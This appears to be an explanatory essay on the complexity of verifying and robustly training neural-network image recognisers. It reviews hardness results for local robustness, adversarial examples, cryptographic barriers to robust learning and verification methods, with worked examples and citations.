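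Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that might make verification easy. Verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). It gets easier if the number of ReLUs is limited to a fixed k, because an algorithm can try all 2^k on/off patterns and solve a linear program for each, but image networks have far too many ReLUs for this.

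These theorems allow any linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. Local robustness is a special case, and special cases of hard problems are often easy. But *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an image has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks that return labels. Proving local robustness is therefore coNP-complete. This result is the strongest support for premise 1 because it concerns a question that engineers ask about recognisers.

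Soltanalian's network shows why the special case is still hard. We can treat its inputs as the pixels of a grey-scale picture and turn it into a recogniser with two labels, one that always scores τ and one that scores whatever the network outputs. For a mid-grey picture, with every pixel at 1/2, each clause contributes −1/6, so the recogniser picks the first label. The pictures within a radius of 1/2 of this one are exactly those with every pixel between 0 and 1. At least one of them gets the second label exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

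A radius of 1/2 lets every pixel take any value from black to white, far more than a robustness test normally allows. But the first layer can multiply each pixel's deviation from the starting picture by any constant. With a factor of 63.75, a change of two brightness steps out of 255 has the same effect as a change of 1/2 had before. The pictures that correspond to assignments are then ordinary digital images, in which every pixel is two steps lighter or darker than in the starting picture. So neither a small radius nor a restriction to digital images makes the general problem easy.

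Katz and colleagues verified real networks despite this NP-hardness. Their paper, Reluplex, mainly presents a verifier of the same name, which they tried on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and turns sensor readings about two aircraft into steering advice. Splitting every ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case would produce 2^300 subproblems. Reluplex splits a ReLU only when necessary, and many never needed splitting. It proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

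### Proofs of danger and proofs of safety

A mislabelled image within the radius is a short proof that a recogniser is not locally robust. A proof of robustness has to show that no image within the radius is mislabelled, and no known type of proof is short for every robust network.

Whatever format is used for proofs of safety, some safe networks probably have no proof that is both short and quick to check. If every safe network had a certificate of polynomial length that a program could check in polynomial time, the safety question would be in NP. Since that question is coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP would be in NP too, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists believe that they are not.

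A "short" proof here is one no longer than a fixed power of the size of the network. Every safe network has some proof that it is safe. A program could list all the on/off patterns and use linear programming to show that the output stays below the threshold for each one, but that list can be exponentially long.

The length of proof needed also depends on the threshold. For the network with eight clauses, it is easy to prove that the output never exceeds 8/3, because no clause contributes more than 1/3. The same argument shows that the output never exceeds m/3 for any formula with m clauses, and its length grows only in proportion to m. But proving that the output never exceeds the slightly lower threshold of m/3 − 1/6 amounts to proving that the formula is unsatisfiable, which may require a very long proof.

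A proof can also be short but hard to find. An adversarial example, for instance, is easy to check, but finding one is NP-hard in the worst case. In practice, fast search methods often do well. Marro and Lombardi ran seven of them together on small networks trained on handwritten digits or small colour photographs. On average, the closest adversarial example they found was 2% to 5% further from the original image than the closest one that existed. If such a search finds nothing within the radius, that is good evidence of robustness, but not a proof.

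The distinction matters if manufacturers are to prove to a regulator that their recognisers are safe. If a short proof exists but is hard to find, the manufacturer can spend months of computing time searching for it, and the regulator can check it in minutes. If no short proof exists, that search doesn't help, because the regulator would need an impossibly long time just to read the proof.

The two obstacles also rest on different assumptions. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can decide for every network whether it is safe. The claim that some safe networks have no short proof requires NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP but may not follow from it. Every safe network might have a short proof even if no fast program can find them all. Even if NP ≠ coNP, the theorem does not identify which safe networks lack short proofs, and a trained recogniser need not be one of them.

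### How the complexity changes with the question

Engineers may have questions about a network besides whether it is locally robust, and some of these belong to other complexity classes. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∀ℝ contains the complementary problems, which reduce to deciding whether such a system has no solution. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. ∃ℝ and PSPACE both contain all of NP, and most theorists expect them to be larger than NP.

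| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does some input in the box push the output of a ReLU network above the threshold? | NP-complete |
| Is a ReLU network locally robust at a given image? | coNP-complete |
| Do two ReLU networks compute the same function? | coNP-complete |
| The same three questions for networks without ReLUs or other non-linear units | in P |
| Can some weights within a tolerance, together with some permitted input, produce a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete, even without ReLUs |
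| Is the output of a ReLU network acceptable for all weights within a tolerance and all permitted inputs? | ∀ℝ-complete |

When engineers shrink a recogniser to fit the computer in a car, they may need to check whether the smaller network computes the same function as the original. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-hard. For any 3-SAT formula, one can build a ReLU network that outputs 0 for every input if the formula is unsatisfiable, and outputs 1 for some input if it is satisfiable. This network computes the same function as one that always outputs 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so comparing the two networks decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

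Wurm also shows that it is coNP-complete to decide whether some of a network's inputs, such as the rows of pixels that normally show the sky, have no effect on its output. A verifier can decide this by checking whether two copies of the network always give the same output when they receive the same road pixels but independently chosen sky pixels.

A question can become harder if it combines "for every" with "there is". An example is whether every image in some region has an adversarial example nearby, which would mean the recogniser is not robust anywhere in that region. Refuting this requires presenting an image and proving that the recogniser is locally robust there, and checking local robustness is itself a coNP problem. Wurm places the question one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which each further alternation between "for every"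 and "there is" adds a level. Whether the question is among the hardest at that level is still open.

All of these questions assume the weights are known exactly, but some analogue chips store weights imprecisely, and radiation can change a stored value. Wurm asks whether some combination of weights within a tolerance, together with some permitted input, can produce a forbidden output. This problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, for which all the usual verification questions are in P.

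Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, so the result is linear in the inputs if the weights are known, but contains products of unknowns if the weights are also unknown. For example, if an input of 1 passes through a connection with weight p and then one with weight q, the result is pq, and a specification that requires this result to be 1 forces q to equal 1/p. Conditions of the form pq = 1 and p + q = r are enough to encode every problem in ∃ℝ.

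Tighter tolerances do not remove the hardness, which persists even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows. The proof does need some weights to appear on two connections. This is normal in image networks, whose convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Whether the problem is equally hard when each weight appears only once is an open question. (Soltanalian's main theorem concerns a different kind of uncertainty, random noise added to the weights before verification starts.)

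Complete verifiers treat the weights as constants and the on/off states of the ReLUs as choices, so that everything else is linear. Wurm points out that unless ∃ℝ = NP, problems with uncertain weights cannot be efficiently translated into this form, so tools for them need methods for polynomials.

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the numbers they calculate with. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a specified output remains NP-complete when the network runs with limited-precision numbers and the specification consists of linear inequalities. The reduction from 3-SAT still works because the repaired network of Sälzer and Lange can be built from the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, which ordinary number formats store exactly. Its sums never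 exceed the number of clauses, so ten bits before the binary point are enough for 1,000 clauses.

An earlier result had suggested that limited precision raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to two other features in combination. The specification must be able to refer to individual bits, and the number format must be part of the problem, separate from a network whose weights are exact fractions. A problem can then specify million-bit arithmetic with a seven-digit number, which makes a single input vastly longer than the problem's description. With both features, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers and at least as hard for floating-point numbers. Checking a recogniser already stored in the 8-bit or 16-bit format of a real chip avoids this difficulty and belongs to the same class as checking the idealised network. But a tool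 that assumes exact arithmetic may certify a property that fails on the chip because of rounding.

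## Whether a robust recogniser can be learned efficiently

Training is a search for good weights within a layout, called the architecture, that the engineer has chosen. If no efficient search can find weights that make a network both accurate and robust, fast verifiers will not help, because engineers will have no robust network to verify.

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible reasons why all known image networks have adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many training examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. A classifier is any program that assigns labels to inputs. The first reason is unlikely for photographs, since people seem to be fairly robust classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues proved a theorem that counts against the second, and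 constructed two tasks in which the obstacle is computation.

### Few examples, but a very long search

Suppose one of 2^1000 candidate classifiers is perfectly robust, meaning that it correctly labels every picture from some source and every variant within the perturbation radius. A learner can test all the candidates on the training examples and discard any that mislabels an example or one of its permitted variants. A candidate that fails on more than 1% of pictures has at most a 0.99^n chance of surviving n independent examples, so about 70,000 examples are enough to eliminate every such candidate with 95% confidence. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 examples.

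The theorem of Bubeck and colleagues is more general. It allows the best candidate to make some errors, and it covers infinite families of tasks that a finite family approximates well. For example, if a neural network could generate the pictures for each label, the number of examples needed would grow roughly in proportion to the network's number of weights times its number of layers.

Requiring robustness can still raise the number of examples needed. Bubeck and colleagues mention a simple task with d input numbers where ordinary learning needs only one example, but robust learning needs a number that grows at least in proportion to √d. For a thumbnail with 3,072 values, however, √d is only about 55.

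The learner in the theorem would take too long to run, because it goes through all 2^1000 candidates, or about 10^301. If the candidates are ReLU networks, even testing one of them on one example means checking local robustness, which is coNP-complete. The theorem leaves open whether there is a faster method.

### A label that only a key reveals

The first of the two hard tasks comes from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string of bits into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. For a generator that turns 500 bits into 1,000, the task is to label 1,000-bit strings as "generated" or "random".

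A computer with unlimited time can robustly tell generated strings from random ones. At most 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible strings are generated, so the chance that a random string is within 100 flipped bits of a generated one is at most about 2 in 100 billion. A classifier could compare its input with every generated string and answer "generated" if one is within 50 flips. It would almost always be right, even after an attacker had flipped any 50 bits. But no efficient program can do much better than guessing, because the generator is pseudorandom.

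In this version, the robust classifier exists but is too slow to use. Bubeck and colleagues wanted a task whose robust classifier is fast but hard to find, so they used a generator whose secret key is the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone who knows the key can quickly recognise generated strings. The training examples contain enough information to determine the key, but an efficient learner that used this information would refute a standard assumption of cryptography.

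The last step is to add one bit that gives the label. Ordinary training quickly learns to use this bit and reaches perfect accuracy. But an attacker who is allowed to change a single bit can make it useless, and the label can then be predicted only with the key. The task is therefore easy to learn if nobody tampers with the inputs, but intractable to learn robustly.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out that the key in this construction works only on intact strings. If an attacker has flipped some bits, the classifier has to try every combination of flips that might undo the damage. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to flip three bits and 10^85 ways to flip 50, so the classifier is fast only if the attacker can change very few. Degwekar and colleagues solved this problem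 with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits that let a program repair the string before it applies the key. Their task has a fast classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits. The proof that the task is hard to learn assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptography needs at least this assumption.

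In another of their tasks, which needs a stronger assumption, an efficient program can learn to generate new examples of both labels, but no efficient program can learn to label them robustly. Software that produces convincing pictures of pedestrians therefore does not guarantee that a robust pedestrian recogniser can be learned efficiently.

### A label that averages do not reveal

Bubeck and colleagues prove that their other task is hard without relying on an unproved assumption, but only for learners in the statistical query model. Such a learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query averages over all of them, such as the share of pedestrian pictures that are darker at the bottom than at the top, and the answers are accurate to within a stated tolerance. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, fits this model because each step depends on how a small change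 to the weights would affect the average error. A method that compares each new picture with the most similar stored example does not fit, because it needs the individual examples.

The inputs are points with d coordinates. In almost every direction, the points of both labels follow the same bell curve. They differ only in a few hidden directions, and even there, simple averages such as the mean and variance are the same for both labels. In the simplest case, there is one hidden direction. Along it, points with label A have the value −1 or 1 with equal probability, while points with label B have the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each. For both labels, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the average cube is 0, as for the bell curve.

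Anyone who knows the hidden direction can distinguish the labels robustly, because the values for A and B are at least 0.73 apart. A learner who doesn't know it has to search an enormous number of possible directions, and learns almost nothing from averages along a wrong one. The full construction uses more values, so that many more averages agree. It also uses several hidden directions and a little noise. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with a power of d, even if the answers are extremely precise.

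This task has an additional coordinate that is 0 for the first label and a tiny positive number for the second, so ordinary training succeeds easily. Once the perturbation radius exceeds that number, an attacker can erase this difference.

### How far photographs resemble these tasks

Image networks often rely on faint patterns that, like the giveaway in the constructed tasks, go with a label in the training data and can be erased by a small change to the input. After such a change, any passer-by would still recognise the pedestrian in a photograph, whereas what remains of the input in a constructed task looks like noise to anyone without the key or the hidden direction.

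Bubeck and colleagues think the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar theorem holds for natural data. They add that the question is hard even to state, because there is no consensus on what a natural distribution of images should look like. Premise 4 is therefore a problem for the sceptic's argument here too, because a theorem about learning to recognise pedestrians would need a mathematical description of street scenes.

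Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to expect that robust learning is easier for photographs. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task yields a one-way function. They would find it "very surprising" if cryptography arose from natural tasks such as labelling images, so they suggest that efficient robust learning is possible for such tasks and that nobody has found the right algorithm yet. That suggestion is a judgement of plausibility, and the theorem behind it uses a demanding definition of "hard to learn", in which a single efficient attacker must defeat every efficient learner. Photographs could be hard to learn robustly in some weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

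Cryptographic hardness can also protect a trained classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that has adversarial examples, but efficient attackers seldom find them.

### Robust weights for a single image

These constructions concern learning from random examples. Marro and Lombardi, whose local robustness result appeared in the previous section, also studied a worst-case version of training in which the only data is a single image. Given an architecture, an image and a perturbation radius, the problem is to decide whether some choice of weights makes the network locally robust at that image. They proved that this problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that every y satisfies a given condition?", where a program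 can quickly check the condition for any given x and y. Here x is the choice of weights and y is the altered image.

The problem includes a rule about which weights are valid. Without such a rule, setting all the weights to zero would always work.

The proof turns a logical formula with two groups of variables into a network, with the first group as weights and the second as pixels. For the formula "A and B", where A is a weight and B is a pixel, the network is robust if training sets A to false, because the output is then false whatever the pixel is. If training sets A to true, changing the pixel changes the output. With thousands of variables in each group, finding good weights can be extremely hard, because even checking one setting of the weights means considering every combination of pixels.

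If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different, as most theorists believe, robust training is harder in the worst case than attacking. Even a machine that could instantly find an adversarial example for any network could not efficiently find robust weights for every architecture. Marro and Lombardi suggest this may explain why researchers soon broke so many published defences.

That explanation is speculative. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks in the proof without considering how likely these are to arise in practice. An engineer can also change the architecture if training fails, whereas the theorem concerns a learner who must use the architecture the problem specifies.

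Marro and Lombardi also propose checking each image when it arrives instead of training the network to be robust. Their system, Counter-Attack, attacks its own network to test whether any image within the radius would receive a different label. If the attack is exact, meaning that it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, no change within the radius can alter the label unnoticed. This reverses the asymmetry, because running the defence is NP-hard and defeating it with larger changes is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For a car, however, an exact check of every frame may take too long, and the car still needs to respond sensibly when an image fails the check.

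### Stable networks that training does not find

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) proved two theorems about networks that exist but that training does not produce. The first concerns network size and does not depend on computing time.

The construction works even for pictures with only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The correct label depends only on the first pixel and switches at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the bands of brightness between switches get thinner towards black. In the training pictures, the second pixel also reveals the label, because it is exactly black for one label and very slightly brighter for the other.

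Even a small network can label every training and test picture correctly by reading the second pixel. If an attacker makes that pixel black, only the stripes along the first pixel's brightness scale still indicate the label. The output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces along that scale, so the network cannot switch labels thousands of times, as the stripes do. Every network of that size therefore either mislabels some original pictures or has adversarial examples. A larger network can follow all the stripes that occur in the data, which makes it both accurate and robust.

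The theorem applies to any architecture that the engineer fixes in advance, given enough data. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that "there is no remedy within the standard DL [deep learning] framework", and that stable networks need dimensions that vary with the data. Their conclusion also covers adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered pictures, because no network of the given size is good enough.

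The theorem requires the number of training and test pictures to exceed a bound that grows with the widths of the hidden layers. Up to a constant factor, the bound is found by adding 1 to each width, multiplying the results and raising the product to the power of 3/2. This is about a million pictures for two hidden layers of 100 units, but about 10^45 for ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, which is more than anyone will ever collect. The theorem therefore has little bearing on large image networks, and engineers can choose a larger network when they have more data. Digital pictures also have little room for the construction, because with 256 brightness levels only about 15 of the stripes are at least one level wide.

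The second theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is about computability, or whether any algorithm can solve a problem, however long it runs. They show that for some training sets, there is a network of a given size that fits the labels almost as well as possible, but no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute its outputs on the training pictures with a probability of success above 1/2.

The obstacle is that the algorithm can read the brightness of each pixel to any number of digits, but never gets the exact value. A small network can fit the data perfectly if the second pixel is even slightly brighter than black for one label, but no network of that size can if the pixel is exactly black for both. An algorithm that has read a million zeros after the decimal point still cannot rule out that the next digit is nonzero. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) had proved related results for networks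 that reconstruct images from measurements, as medical scanners do. In some of those problems, an algorithm can reach a certain accuracy, but no algorithm can exceed it.

A faster computer would not help with such problems, so they are not evidence of intractability in the sense of premise 1. The problems also depend on inputs with infinitely many digits, but a training set of digital photographs is a finite list of whole numbers, which a program can read exactly. Rounding errors can still occur during training, which Bastounis and colleagues give as one reason for studying approximate inputs. Engineers can reduce these errors by calculating with more digits.

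### A proof that would also rule out ImageNet

The most ambitious claim about the intractability of learning covers all human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued that nobody can create a system with human-like cognition by training it on data, because the computation is intractable. If they are right, recognising objects as reliably as people do might also be out of reach.

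Their proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner can obtain any number of examples, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. It must find a program, within a given size limit, whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance. Because this standard is low, a proof that the problem is intractable is a stronger result.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a source of random examples, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some small program predicts every label correctly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. With an efficient learner, one could decide which case holds by running it on the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is known to be intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude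 that AI-by-Learning is intractable too.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objected that this reduction needs a learner that works for every source of examples that a program can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is one highly structured source, and a learner might do well on it but fail on the sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. To show that learning human behaviour is intractable, one would have to describe that behaviour mathematically and prove that it is among the hard cases.

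Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. Replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label" leaves every step of the proof unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, which is easy.

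One could try to repair the argument by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and would usually write down intermediate steps. If the training data include those steps, learning may be much easier, and if they don't, the task is no longer natural.

According to a 2024 report in Neerlandistiek of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Image recognition is learnable in large part because of such assumptions. Convolutional layers, for instance, repeat the same weights across the input, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data.

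Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The objection is convincing because the proof rules out only an efficient method for learning every task that looks learnable, and an engineer needs a method for just one task.

The 2012 network learned to label the ordinary photographs in ImageNet, not to withstand deliberate changes to them. The tasks of Bubeck and colleagues show that learning to label ordinary inputs can be easy even when learning to label them robustly is intractable. However, Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language, which would be an exponentially unlikely accident if producing such beings were intractable. The same reasoning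 applies to sight, since evolution and childhood experience together produced people who recognise objects robustly. It suggests that some feasible process leads to robust recognition, though not that training on labelled photographs is such a process.

### Categories that fill almost the whole space of images

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026) gives a geometric account of adversarial examples that indicates roughly how far current training methods are from human-like robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli compared the pictures that a network confidently classifies as, say, "cat" with real photographs of cats. They made each picture by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step until the network gave the category a probability above 90%. They collected many such pictures and estimated the number of independent directions in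 which they varied.

They measured this mainly with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which a set of pictures varies and gives less weight to directions with little variation. If pictures vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten categories, the space of all images has 3,072 dimensions. The ratio was about 3,060 for the pictures that an ordinary network accepted as members of a category, and about 10 for real photographs from one category. On ImageNet, where the space has 150,528 dimensions, the ratios were over 130,000 and about 20.

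Salvatore and colleagues argue that this mismatch causes adversarial examples. If the category "cat" extends in almost every direction, there is a "cat" very close to any picture of a dog. They calculated this effect for a simplified, ellipsoid-shaped category. The average squared distance from a random image to the category was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it had all 3,072, compared with 512 between two random images.

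They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. Robust accuracy here means the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a set of strong attacks finds no adversarial example within eight brightness steps. The more robust networks had categories with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for this. Even in the most robust networks, the categories still had about 250 dimensions. In a few categories with unusually few dimensions, such as one network's "deer" category with a participation ratio of 80, the pictures that started as noise turned into recognisable animals.

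The correlation comes partly from the method. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to a noise picture is enough to make the network label it "cat", so the collected pictures remain almost as varied as the noise they started from. A high number of dimensions is then another sign of fragility, not necessarily its cause. The ellipsoid calculation supports a causal link, but only for a very simple shape.

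The account also leaves open whether better categories are hard to learn. Training methods have improved considerably since 2019, which gives some grounds for optimism. When Bubeck and colleagues wrote that year, the best defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 50% for changes of roughly this size. But measured robust accuracy depends on the attacks that researchers have tried, and a stronger attack could lower it. Certified training instead aims to produce networks for which a verifier can prove that no attack within the radius will succeed.

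## What worst-case hardness implies for a particular network

If P ≠ NP, no fast verifier can decide local robustness for every network and every image. In premise 2, the sceptic extends this hardness to the networks that engineers build. The theorem alone does not justify that step, because it covers an infinite family of networks, whereas a manufacturer needs proofs about only one. Guerzhoy made the same kind of objection to the proof about learning.

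### One network and all networks

The theorem implies that every fast method fails on some network, but not that every method fails on the same network. Two verifiers may fail on different networks, so an engineer can try both.

Under complexity theory's definitions, a single yes-or-no question cannot be hard. If a particular network is robust at a particular image, a one-line program that prints "robust" gives the right answer immediately. The program gives no reason to trust its answer, but it does solve that one instance, so P ≠ NP cannot rule out a fast program for it. The relevant quantities for a single network are the length of its shortest proof of robustness and the work needed to find that proof, and the theorem does not determine either.

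The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. Deciding whether a trip within a given length exists is NP-complete. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers nevertheless solved one large instance. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. In May 2004 they raised this bound to 855,597, which proved that Helsgaun's trip was optimal. Their proof covers every possible trip, just as a proof of local robustness covers every permitted variant of an image.

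The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, so a solvable instance can still require a great deal of computation. An engineer who wants to prove local robustness at 10,000 test images has to solve 10,000 instances. But the bound from June 2003 was already useful, because it showed that Helsgaun's route was within 0.01% of the best. Similarly, a verifier that cannot prove or disprove robustness at a perturbation radius of two brightness steps may still prove it at a slightly smaller radius.

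Some individual networks are hard to analyse in practice. Anyone can multiply two secret 1,000-bit primes and write the problem of recovering them from the product as a 3-SAT formula. The reduction from 3-SAT then turns the formula into a ReLU network, and finding a violating input means finding the secret primes. Much of today's encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Training on street scenes seems unlikely to produce such a network, though no theorem rules it out.

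Premise 2 would be easier to assess with a theory of typical instances instead of worst-case ones. Barak, Carrell and Favero (2024), in *Computational complexity of deep learning*, survey several measures of hardness for random problems with a hidden solution. Such measures need a precise description of how the instances arise, and nobody has one for verification, where it would have to cover both the networks that training produces and the images they receive.

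### Designing a network for checking

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe systems together with the physicist Max Tegmark, gave a practical form of this reply in the debate about Dickson's critique. He said that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their own software to be verifiable. He was answering the common objection that no program can decide for every other program whether it halts. A careful programmer can write loops that obviously halt, such as one that counts down from 100. If a search might take too long, the programmer can add a time limit and a safe fallback.

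Chip designers already work this way. In 2023, engineers reported a proof that a circuit for dividing 64-bit numbers is correct. The circuit accepts about 10^38 pairs of inputs, but the engineers split the problem into manageable parts, and the proof took seven and a half hours of computing.

Omohundro also argued that a competent programmer already has an informal reason to believe that the code is right, and that writing this reason out as a formal proof makes it only about four to ten times longer. This part of the argument does not apply to a trained recogniser. Its designers chose the architecture and the training data, but the weights came from training, and nobody has an informal argument for why those weights recognise pedestrians. Omohundro did not claim that the argument applies here. He suggested that formal methods might someday help with how autonomous vehicles should navigate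 cities, and proposed starting with more mundane tasks.

Designers can still make a recogniser easier to check. A ReLU is stable for a set of images if it is on for all of them or off for all of them, and a verifier has to consider both cases only for the unstable ones. If a network has 10,000 ReLUs and all but 15 are stable for the permitted variants of a photograph, there are at most 2^15 = 32,768 on/off patterns to check, each with one linear program. Certified training can encourage stability.

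A sceptic can answer that a network designed for checking may recognise objects less well. One example is an input-convex network, whose output can only curve upwards as the input changes. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maximum rate at which such a network's output can change, per unit of total pixel change, can be computed in polynomial time. This rate gives a simple proof of robustness. If the "pedestrian" score leads by 2.8 and the lead can shrink by at most 0.01 per brightness step, changes adding up to fewer than 280 steps cannot alter the label. For general ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, even approximating the maximum rate is NP-hard.

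But convexity is a severe restriction. Suppose an input-convex network computes the "no pedestrian" score minus the "pedestrian" score, and the recogniser answers "pedestrian" whenever the result is at most 0. Any weighted average of two pictures labelled "pedestrian" must then get that label too. A grey-scale photograph of a pedestrian and its negative both show a pedestrian, but their average is a uniform grey rectangle. If the recogniser labels both pictures correctly, it must also label the grey rectangle "pedestrian".

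Other designs may need much less computation, but only experiments can measure how much less accurate they are. Omohundro's reply establishes that an engineer can avoid hard networks, but not that any of the easy ones recognises objects well.

### Random noise does not make every network easy

Worst-case hardness would matter little in practice if hard networks were too contrived to occur there. The network that encodes a 3-SAT formula has weights of exactly 2/3 and −1, while training produces weights with no such pattern. If a tiny random change to the weights always destroyed the hardness, engineers would have a general reason not to worry about it.

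Smoothed analysis tests this idea. An adversary chooses the worst instance, a random process adds a little noise to every number in it, and the analyst calculates the average running time over the noise. The best-known success is with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but only polynomial time on average after noise is added to them. This helps explain why the method works so well in practice.

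Soltanalian proved that verification has no similar guarantee. In the theorem, every weight and constant of the original network lies between −1 and 1, and each is changed by bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time for every original network unless NP ⊆ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomized program can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most theorists doubt that it contains all of NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose units each have at most three inputs.

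The proof uses the network that counts satisfied clauses, but it needs a larger margin than the basic reduction provides. In the basic reduction, the highest output may be only 1/6 above or below the threshold, however large the formula is. The number of noisy weights grows with the number of clauses, m, so for a long formula their combined effect could exceed this margin and change the answer.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that 3-SAT remains NP-hard even when each formula is guaranteed either to be satisfiable or to have at least a tenth of its clauses false under every assignment. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 otherwise. A threshold of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on each side, and this margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

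The effect of the noise also grows in proportion. Soltanalian bounds it by adding up how much each weight could move the output, and for 600 clauses this bound averages only about 5. Because the total comes from thousands of independent changes, it is rarely far from its average. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is less than one in 10^32 for 600 clauses. One could therefore use a verifier that was fast on average for noisy networks to solve the original 3-SAT problem, by building the network, adding the noise, running the verifier with a time limit and reading off the answer.

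Simulations illustrate why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of small networks with eight clauses each and measured how much noise the margin could absorb in half of the trials. When every copy contributed to the margin, the tolerable noise was nearly the same with 128 copies (0.00113) as with one (0.00115). When only one copy contributed, it fell to 0.0000085 with 128 copies.

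This rules out messy weights alone making exact verification fast. It adds little support for premise 2, because the network can still be a worst case before the noise is added. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and lists conditions under which fast methods may exist, including a small number of unstable units, a fixed number of inputs, special architectures and margins that arise from training. The noise is also very small. A chip that stores weights between −1 and 1 in eight bits rounds them by up to about 0.004, which is eight times the standard deviation in the theorem. A verifier that was fast only with noise as large as this rounding would not contradict the result.

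### How the number of inputs matters

Froese and colleagues study networks with few inputs. If a network has two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight on/off patterns of three ReLUs never occurs. The fraction of patterns that can occur shrinks quickly as the number of units grows. One hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has 2^100, or about 10^30, conceivable patterns, but with two inputs at most 5,051 of them occur.

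A layer of n units with d inputs creates at most roughly n^d regions, and each further hidden layer can divide every region into about n^d smaller ones. The network is linear within each region, so a verifier can list the regions and solve linear programs for each. Froese and colleagues show that this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the network's size, for a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer.

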